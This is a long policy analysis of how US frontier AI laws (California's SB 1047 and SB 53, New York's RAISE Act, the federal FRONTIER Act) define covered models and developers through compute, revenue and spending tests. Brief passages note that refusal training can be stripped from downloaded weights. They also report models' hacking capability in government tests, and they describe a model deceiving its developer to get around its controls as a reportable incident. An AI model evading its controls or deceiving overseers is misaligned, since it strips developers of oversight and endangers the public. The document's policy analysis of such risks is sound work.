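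Both rules exempt nearly all fine-tuning, which is sensible because no regulator could usefully review every modified model. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. But a small modification can still be dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute. No plausible percentage threshold would cover such a small modification, so any duty to prevent it has to fall on the original developer before it releases the weights.

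### Narrow models

The state laws don't cover a model trained only on protein or DNA sequences because it is not a foundation model, so lowering the compute threshold would not change that. To cover such models, a legislature would need a separate definition, like the biological category in Biden's executive order, or rules for the laboratories and suppliers that turn a design into a physical substance.

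General-purpose models can also operate narrow tools. If a frontier model uses a biology tool to help design a weapon, California's definition of catastrophic risk still applies, provided the frontier model materially contributed to the harm. The law does not apply when a person uses the tool without a frontier model.

### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker made a large part of this argument in a 2024 paper. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as warning that many performance improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training compute. She singled out inference compute as something that could greatly increase a model's risk.

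Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but overlooked the threshold's role as a first filter, used alongside capability tests. They also distinguished efficiency gains, which they described as gradual improvements in technique, from deliberate evasion.

Hooker's account of the mechanisms has held up well. The reply still works for harmless models that the filter picks out, because testing can clear them, but it works much less well for dangerous models that the filter misses, because they may never be tested. The required compute may also change by a factor of ten in a year, which is faster than "gradual" suggests. Whether the filter is still worth having depends on how capable the missed models are.

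### How much danger lies below 10^26?

The best available evidence comes from *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. They are an imperfect stand-in for models below the threshold, since a developer could also release the weights of a model above it. But the compute estimates in Epoch AI's May table for leading open-weight models are far below 10^26. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b all fall between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24. The table gives no estimate for GLM-5 or its successors.

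Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. Public benchmarks may overstate the open models' capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

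Hacking ability is closer to what the laws are about. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October.

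Even if open models trail closed ones by only several months, the difference in capability can be large. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

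Models behind the frontier can still do real damage. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Low prices make repeated attempts practical. AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

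So the 10^26 threshold probably still captures most of the danger from abilities that nobody has had before, but it captures much less of the danger from abilities that are six months to a year old and available without safeguards. None of these studies measures how much of the risk comes from models below the threshold, and evidence about hacking does not settle the question for biological weapons. I still would not treat that share as negligible, and the fact that a model used less than 10^26 operations is now weak evidence that it is safe.

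### Capability tests as a second way in

A law could cover a model if it exceeds a compute threshold or shows a specified dangerous ability in testing. The second condition would reach efficient, distilled and heavily post-trained models without requiring a regulator to work out how their developers made them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities.

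The main difficulty with a capability trigger is timing. AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models, but often after release, when nobody can recall the copies. A capability trigger would therefore need a duty to test before release, and the law would have to say which developers that duty covers. It could use a lower compute threshold. Developers above 10^24 or 10^25, say, would run a short set of tests, and only those whose models showed a dangerous ability would take on the full duties. Tests can also miss abilities. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its setup to get the best from them.

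A capability standard could be relative or absolute. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, an approach the Center for Data Innovation favors because it keeps the category small. But a model can fall outside a relative standard merely because its rivals have improved. If an ability was dangerous in February, a model that acquires it in August is safer only to the extent that defenders have prepared in the meantime. An absolute standard, such as the ability to complete a particular simulated attack, would cover that model until a regulator decided the ability no longer posed a serious threat.

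## What does a company-size test add, and whom does it let out?

A compute threshold covers powerful models, and a company-size test then limits the heavier duties to their larger developers. California's test is annual gross revenue above $500 million. Legislators add such tests mainly to spare small firms. *SB 53* (2025), a July bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives this as the reason for the bill's first revenue threshold, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested. But whether a lab counts as small depends a lot on how you measure size.

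### Four measures of size

*Annual revenue* tracks how much a company sells. It is the easiest of the four to check, because listed companies publish audited accounts and private ones have tax returns that a state could demand. But it includes sales from the whole business, not just AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published shortly before the bill's final vote, cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a company-level threshold can cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

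That worry mostly disappears when the law also has a compute test. A bank that licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under SB 53, however large its revenue. A bank that trained its own model with more than 10^26 operations would be acting as a frontier lab, and it is hard to see why its other business should exempt it. More seriously, a revenue test misses labs that train powerful models before they earn much revenue.

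*Revenue from AI alone* leaves out the bank's other income. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue" as one of two ways to meet the size test. This measure tracks how far a company's models have reached paying customers. It is harder to check, because companies often sell AI as part of something else. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office suite and raises the price by 10 percent, its AI revenue could be the extra 10 percent, the whole subscription or something in between. The measure also misses a company that gives its models away and earns its money from advertising.

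*Compute cost* is the price of the computing power used for training. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act counted it. It largely repeats the compute threshold in dollars. An outsider can estimate it from chip-hours and rental prices, but the estimate depends on which computing is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run. Suppose a developer spends $115 million on a run, including $20 million on restarts and abandoned versions. Under those guidelines, it could report $95 million and stay below a $100 million threshold. Compute cost also misses efficient developers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper.

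*Spending on AI development* includes salaries and experiments as well as the final training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending rises before revenue does, so this measure covers a new lab early. It misses companies that build capable models cheaply, such as developer D.

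Checking AI spending requires access to a company's books and rules for reading them. The bill text of the federal FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office, counts money paid or incurred regardless of how the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. If a company buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and spreads the cost over four years, its accounts may show an expense of only $300 million a year, but the bill would count the full $1.2 billion. Spending is harder to count for a data center that both trains models and runs them for customers, because the bill's list of development activities does not include running a finished model. The company would have to divide the cost between the two uses, and it would have a reason to assign as much as possible to serving customers.

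### What each test does to developer B

Developer B has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, but its revenue is $5 million, so under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, B's transparency report must include a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items describes the harm the model could do if misused. B does not have to publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments or give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

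Other tests would treat B very differently. The table assumes that all of C's revenue comes from AI and that D distilled its models from one of A's. Developer A passes every test.

| Test for the fuller duties | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | lighter duties only | exempt | exempt |
| RAISE Act of June 2025: a frontier model and over $100 million in total compute cost | covered | exempt | covered |
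| Anthropic's 2026 proposal: over 10^25 operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI spending | covered | covered | exempt |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause: over $1 billion in AI spending | covered | exempt | exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier: over 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | lighter duties only | exempt | exempt |

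The FRONTIER Act leaves B out of its large tier, even though B spends more than enough on AI research and development. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office shows that a company must meet both a spending test and a revenue test, and B fails the revenue test because it has almost no customers. This is surprising because Rep. Scott Franklin praises the bill for tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

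It is hard to say how many real labs resemble B, because a company with nothing to sell has little reason to publish its training compute. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resembled B financially in April 2025, when it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. It was not publicly known whether the lab had trained a model with close to 10^26 operations. The group is probably small, since Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26 by October 2025, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

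A revenue test could exempt more labs. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold in the state laws. WIRED disagreed, arguing that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital and that a handful of startups might meet the threshold. But a revenue test doesn't count capital, and a startup can raise billions of dollars years before it earns $500 million.

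### Affiliates, look-back periods and foreign developers

A company could try to stay under a revenue threshold by training its models in one subsidiary and selling them through another. SB 53 prevents this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. Google DeepMind's total, for example, includes the advertising revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

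An investor can influence a company without controlling it. If A bought B outright, A's $10 billion in revenue would count toward B's total, but if A only took a 20 percent stake and supplied all of B's chips, its revenue would probably not count, as long as neither the stake nor the supply contract gave A control. B could then have a very large company's money and computing power and still be a small company under the law. A spending test handles this case better because it counts B's spending wherever the money came from.

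The *look-back period* is the time over which a law measures a company's size. SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year, which delays coverage for a company that grows quickly. Suppose B launches a product in January 2027 and earns $200 million a month. It passes $500 million in mid-March but does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028, more than nine months later. That delay is longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. By the time B had to publish a framework, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the one B launched with.

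The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month lookback period, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. If the bill adds up spending over that period, a lab that spends $350 million a year passes $1 billion in its third year, but would never pass an annual $1 billion test. A long window also keeps a company covered for some time after it cuts its budget. Some duties start later, and PolicyRisk reports that audits would start within a year or 90 days after a developer qualifies.

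Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause avoids most of the delay by counting planned spending. B would be covered as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion that year. But outsiders cannot see a company's plans, and the company can revise them.

The same size tests apply to foreign developers. SB 53's definition does not limit revenue to sales in California or the United States, and the FRONTIER Act counts spending in "interstate or foreign commerce". Moving a lab abroad would therefore not reduce the revenue or spending counted under either text. It would make the figures harder to check, because a state attorney general has little power to inspect the books of a private company in China. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its published size and training data, but they have no similar way to estimate a private company's revenue.

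### Should smaller firms be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption point out that compliance costs are largely fixed. A company needs lawyers, security staff and testers to write and follow a safety framework, whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand. If this work costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of A's revenue and 100 percent of B's.

They also worry that if only established companies can afford to comply, regulation will protect them from the challengers most likely to take their customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators have little technical expertise and should focus it on the companies at the frontier. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, argues that small developers whose models pose little danger should not carry the burden. It suggests a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research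 or capital spending.

These are good reasons not to regulate most startups, but *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold already exempts them because training above it costs so much. A revenue test additionally exempts only firms that can afford such a training run but have not yet sold much. Compliance costs of $5 million are a third of one percent of B's annual AI spending.

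Arnold and Bernardo draw a similar distinction. They worry more about burdening innovation where many small startups are trying out AI in risky new settings, such as healthcare, than where a few large companies receive large, stable investments, as in frontier development. SB 53 has the kind of lighter tier for smaller firms that they recommend, although that tier requires very little.

Another reply is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. *More on SB 53* says that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer just because a lean startup trained it. The post does not argue for wider coverage, since its author thinks the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. But the size test is still inconsistent. If a safety framework is worth requiring from A because of what its model can do, the same reason applies to B.

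The post also warns of *cliff effects*, where companies limit their growth to stay below a threshold, and gives France's rules for firms with fifty employees as an example. This seems a minor problem for SB 53. A company approaching $500 million in revenue would lose far more by turning customers away than it would spend on a framework. Cliff effects could matter more if a law attached expensive duties, such as licensing, to the same threshold.

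Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a different objection to SB 53. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build risky models. DeepSeek is a poor example because, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note, its latest models at the time fell below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have covered them. B is a better example because only the revenue test keeps it out of the upper tier.

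The case for a size test gets stronger as the compute threshold gets lower. Jack Clark estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million at 2024 prices, which many startups could afford. A law set at 10^25 with no size test would cover small companies, which is one reason to pair the two, as Anthropic's 2026 framework does. Even so, the investor David Sacks objects that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

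### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further and have frontier AI law mainly regulate companies rather than models, an approach they call *entity-based regulation*. They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House science office.

Their first argument is that training compute is getting harder to define. A legislature has to decide how to count failed runs and synthetic data, and when training ends if models start learning continuously after release. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The legislature would have to decide whether the new model is also covered. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state and not in another.

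They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that lets a foreign government build powerful models of its own, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together, and rules applied to each model separately could miss that danger. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without sensitive knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge.

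US law already makes a similar distinction in other industries. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it goes on sale, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, since their products change constantly and share staff, security and infrastructure.

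This approach would also simplify some duties. SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so somebody has to decide when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and report big decisions in between. The line between one model and the next would then matter much less.

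One objection is that companies could split their spending among several legal entities to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes disregard a corporate structure that exists to avoid liability. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier. This reply is convincing for companies in the United States, but less so for those whose records are abroad.

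The harder objection is that a spending threshold misses dangerous models from companies that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because those companies would be the first to encounter new risks. They also favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

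That concession matters because cheaper models catch up quickly. A spending test solves the problem of B but not that of D, which spends $400 million a year and would fall outside a $1 billion threshold however capable its distilled models became.

Their trigger also has definitional problems. The sample clause covers work aimed at models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could argue for years about whether that describes its research. If the cost of competing keeps rising, a fixed $1 billion threshold will also cover more companies that are well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company threshold to need fewer updates than a model threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. The list of leading companies may well change slowly, but their budgets are less likely to.

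They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings a company under the law and the duties then apply to its conduct as a whole. SB 53 is partly like this, since the frameworks it requires must cover internal governance, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models. A newer proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with binding rules and a government supervisor. Its rules would apply to companies, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to determine which companies had to join.

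## How did coverage change in California from SB 1047 to SB 53?

California legislators passed two frontier AI bills: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. Both bills use the 10^26 threshold, but legislators kept changing the other conditions for coverage, and so changed which developers and models were covered.

### SB 1047 loses its capability tests

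State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The introduced version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, if its developer could reasonably expect it to score about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute, or if it fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. Cost and company size did not affect coverage.

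The performance tests would have covered one of D's distilled models if it performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations. The drawback was that D would have been unsure whether a model was covered, because it would have had to predict the model's scores before training, and the bill left the choice of benchmarks to industry practice and standards bodies.

The drafting was also rough. The words "in 2024" followed the compute figure, so read literally, the bill could cover a model trained in 2025 only through its performance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, those words had been left in by mistake and Wiener had agreed to remove them. The version the senate passed in May put the year in the performance test instead, which usefully fixed the comparison at 2024 standards.

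The February version also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. The developer could certify a model before training it if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that had already been certified. For example, if developer A had certified a stronger model, developer B could have certified its own based on that comparison.

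By mid-June both capability clauses were gone. *SB 1047* (2024), a June 18 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a definition that required more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The committee's amendments also removed the capability exemption, so from then on coverage depended only on operations and training cost.

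The committee stressed the dollar figure to reassure startups, and pointed out that only the Legislature could change it. But it wanted a new state body to be able to adjust the compute threshold starting in 2027, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm and one trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The cost condition would still have limited that power. At the price B paid, $100 million buys about 6.7×10^25 operations. If the state had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, C's model, at 6×10^25 operations, would have cost $90 million and stayed outside the law.

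The final bill also raised the cost threshold each year with consumer prices, so models would have fallen out of coverage even faster as computing got cheaper.

### Fine-tuned models

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for companies that fine-tuned another developer's covered model. In the June version, a company that used at least 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for the fine-tuned model.

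The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data, while the threshold for further training was almost a third of the compute required for a model to be covered.

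LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations and added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 prices Jack Clark used, fine-tuning at that scale cost about $21 million, so the new condition would have exempted few companies at first.

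The same $10 million figure also appeared in the definition of a "covered model derivative", the category for models with less fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might have read the clause differently. The wording could have mattered because cheap fine-tuning can be enough to strip a model's safeguards.

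### The governor's objection to SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" (reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). He also thought the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

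His point about small models was good, and the efficient models released since then have strengthened it. The performance tests that legislators removed would have partly addressed it by covering efficient general-purpose models, though probably not specialized ones. His point about high-risk settings is weaker for a law about mass casualties, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a hospital or a bank also uses it.

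SB 53 does not fix the problem Newsom described. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and no performance test, and it applies only to foundation models, a limit SB 1047 did not have. Legislators mostly responded to the veto by making the duties lighter. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut their models down and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

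SB 53 also leaves out the operators of large computing clusters. SB 1047 would have required them to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model. Under the June version, they would also have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state. Officials could then have found developers above the 10^26 threshold without relying on the developers.

### July 2025: a revenue test

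In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. At a committee hearing on July 16, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. This would have exempted any company below that figure, however powerful its models, including B, which the earlier version fully covered.

In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the change partly by citing the governor's working group, which had concluded that compute works best as an initial filter. But if developers must meet both a compute threshold and a revenue condition to be covered, the revenue condition cannot bring in a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The working group had also called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable".

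The July amendments also deleted a draft finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". Keeping that finding would have weakened the case for a revenue test.

In other ways the July version was broader than the final law. Its duties applied to a large developer's foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. The developer could exclude a model by explaining in its safety protocol why the model posed no material catastrophic risk.

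The July version also allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, using capabilities or financial resources if compute was no longer a good measure. The definition still had to target well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers or those well behind the frontier became dangerous, the Attorney General could only propose a remedy to the Legislature. So the Attorney General could probably have covered B again, since B spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, but probably not D.

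### September 2025: coverage edits and deleted duties

By September the bill had changed again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, including both changes to coverage and deleted duties. The table compares only the coverage provisions.

| Coverage provision | After the July amendments | September text |
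|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million, counting the developer alone | $500 million, counting affiliates too |
| Developers above 10^26 operations but below the revenue threshold | no duties | lighter duties |
| A large developer's models below 10^26 | covered unless the developer explained an exclusion | not covered |
| Theft of model weights | always a reportable incident | reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
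| A model first reaching a danger threshold set by its developer | reportable | not reportable in itself |
| Contractors who report dangers | protected from retaliation | not protected |
| Power to redefine a covered developer | Attorney General, within limits | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

Two of these edits widened coverage. Counting affiliates' revenue did so, as did adding the lighter tier, at least for companies with revenue below $100 million, which the July version had exempted completely. The new tier brought B back under the law. Raising the revenue threshold, however, reduced the duties of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

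Dropping models below 10^26 may have been one of the larger changes, though it released no company from coverage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 are both below the threshold. Under the July version, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report for each new model of this kind or explain why the model was excluded. Under the final law, it has to do neither. The state encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but does not require them to.

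The main duty that legislators deleted was the independent audit, which the September text of SB 53 does not require. SB 1047 would have required one every year from 2026. The July version of SB 53 delayed this until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a large developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The developer would have kept the full report, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary.

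Legislators also weakened a disclosure duty. Large developers would have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but now they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which made it cheaper to ignore the law but didn't change who was covered or what they had to do.

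Removing the audit requirement changed nothing for Company B, because the July version had already exempted B. The requirement mattered for companies like A, which would have been covered under any of the revenue thresholds legislators considered.

### What each tier owes

The final law has two tiers. The table draws on the committee's September analysis and on the enacted definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

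| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any role for outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | nothing further |
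| Honesty | no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | also none about following its own framework |
| Employees who report dangers | no retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks | also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Frontier AI framework | none required | write, publish and follow one, review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
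| Risks from internal use | none required | send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | does not apply | applies |

The incident and whistleblower rules are the most useful parts of the lower tier because they can alert California to problems at a company like B that its basic transparency report would not reveal. But a developer has to report an incident only after discovering it, and the lower tier does not require B to look for incidents. For example, a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. B has no duty to test for that behavior or to assess the risk.

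### Which companies are in each tier?

SB 53 does not require developers to register or disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to infer who is in each tier. The placements below are based on evidence available in 2026, and some are more certain than others.

| Developer | Evidence on compute | Revenue | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | outside estimates put at least one model above 10^26 | far above $500 million | upper tier |
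| Anthropic | its letter to legislators described SB 53 as governing developers like itself | far above $500 million | upper tier |
| xAI | Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5×10^26 | depends partly on its affiliates | upper tier if the combined total passes $500 million |
| Google | Anthropic's letter names it as a frontier lab | far above $500 million | probably upper tier |
| Microsoft | Anthropic's letter names it as a frontier lab | far above $500 million | upper tier if it has trained a model above 10^26 |
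| Safe Superintelligence | not publicly known | no product as of April 2025 | lower tier if it has trained a model above 10^26 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro's pre-training used about 10^25 | not relevant below the compute threshold | not covered, unless it has trained a much larger model |

The upper tier probably has about five companies. No company is confirmed to be in the lower tier, although Safe Superintelligence is a plausible candidate.

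It is also uncertain how many companies left the upper tier when the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not give a count. Such a company would need a model above 10^26 operations and revenue between the two figures. The public evidence does not clearly identify one, and the number may well be zero. The law would still cover any such company in its lower tier.

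The higher threshold could matter more for future companies. A lab whose revenue triples every year takes about a year and a half to grow from $100 million to $500 million (log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5). During that time, it would have no legal duty to publish a safety framework, even if its model was the most capable in the world. A slower-growing lab would go without that duty for longer.

### How the four developers fare

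Here is how the successive versions treat the four invented developers.

| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | covered | covered | covered if its model performs well enough | covered if one of its models performs well enough |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | covered | covered | exempt | exempt |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | covered | covered | exempt | exempt |
| SB 53, after the July 16 amendments | covered | exempt | exempt | exempt |
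| SB 53, as enacted | all duties | lower tier only | exempt | exempt |

A is covered throughout, although its duties shrank. B's position changed the most, even though neither its model nor its budget changed.

C is exempt only because it is below the compute threshold. Its revenue is already $700 million, so it would go straight from no duties to the full set as soon as it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations. D could grow to C's size, or A's, and still be exempt as long as it stayed below the threshold.

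## What did New York's amendments to the RAISE Act change?

In March 2026, New York legislators replaced most of the RAISE Act with wording from California's SB 53, changing almost every coverage provision and most of the duties. The version they had passed in June 2025, while California legislators were still revising SB 53, had no revenue test, covered some distilled models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December on condition that legislators later make these changes.

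### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor can veto a bill, sign it as it is, or sign it in exchange for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill, called a *chapter amendment*, that changes the first. Governors like this arrangement because it lets them avoid vetoes that might antagonize legislators, according to City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021).

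*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. Legislators pass a bill that cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor thinks $2,000 is too low but doesn't want the bad publicity of a veto, so she signs the bill, and the limit is $2,000 until legislators raise it to $12,000 in the next session.

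The governor, legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors negotiate chapter amendments in private. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, these agreements are not legally binding, but the group has not heard of anyone stopping a chapter amendment. The public sees the exact wording only when legislators introduce the amending bill. Until then, a general description of the deal can easily leave out a change to a single number in a coverage provision.

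Hochul opened the RAISE Act negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, won back a few provisions. Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which by a literal count was March 19. On paper, the stricter June text was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the whole law to January 1, 2027.

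In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This criticism is fair for some of the duties, since the June text required "appropriate safeguards" without explaining what was appropriate. It applies less to the coverage provisions, which used exact figures for operations and dollars.

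### The coverage provisions side by side

The table compares the June text with the amended law, both as published by the New York State Senate.

| Provision | June 2025 text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | any AI model | foundation models only |
| Compute threshold | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training |
| Cost floor | over $100 million for the final training run | none |
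| Distilled models | covered if the teacher passed both tests above and the distilled model cost over $5 million | covered only if they pass 10^26 themselves |
| Company-size test | over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates |
| Developers that fail the company-size test | no duties | lighter duties |
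| Earliest point of coverage | after training a frontier model | when training begins |
| Buyer of all rights to a frontier model | takes on the developer's duties | not covered unless it has trained a frontier model |
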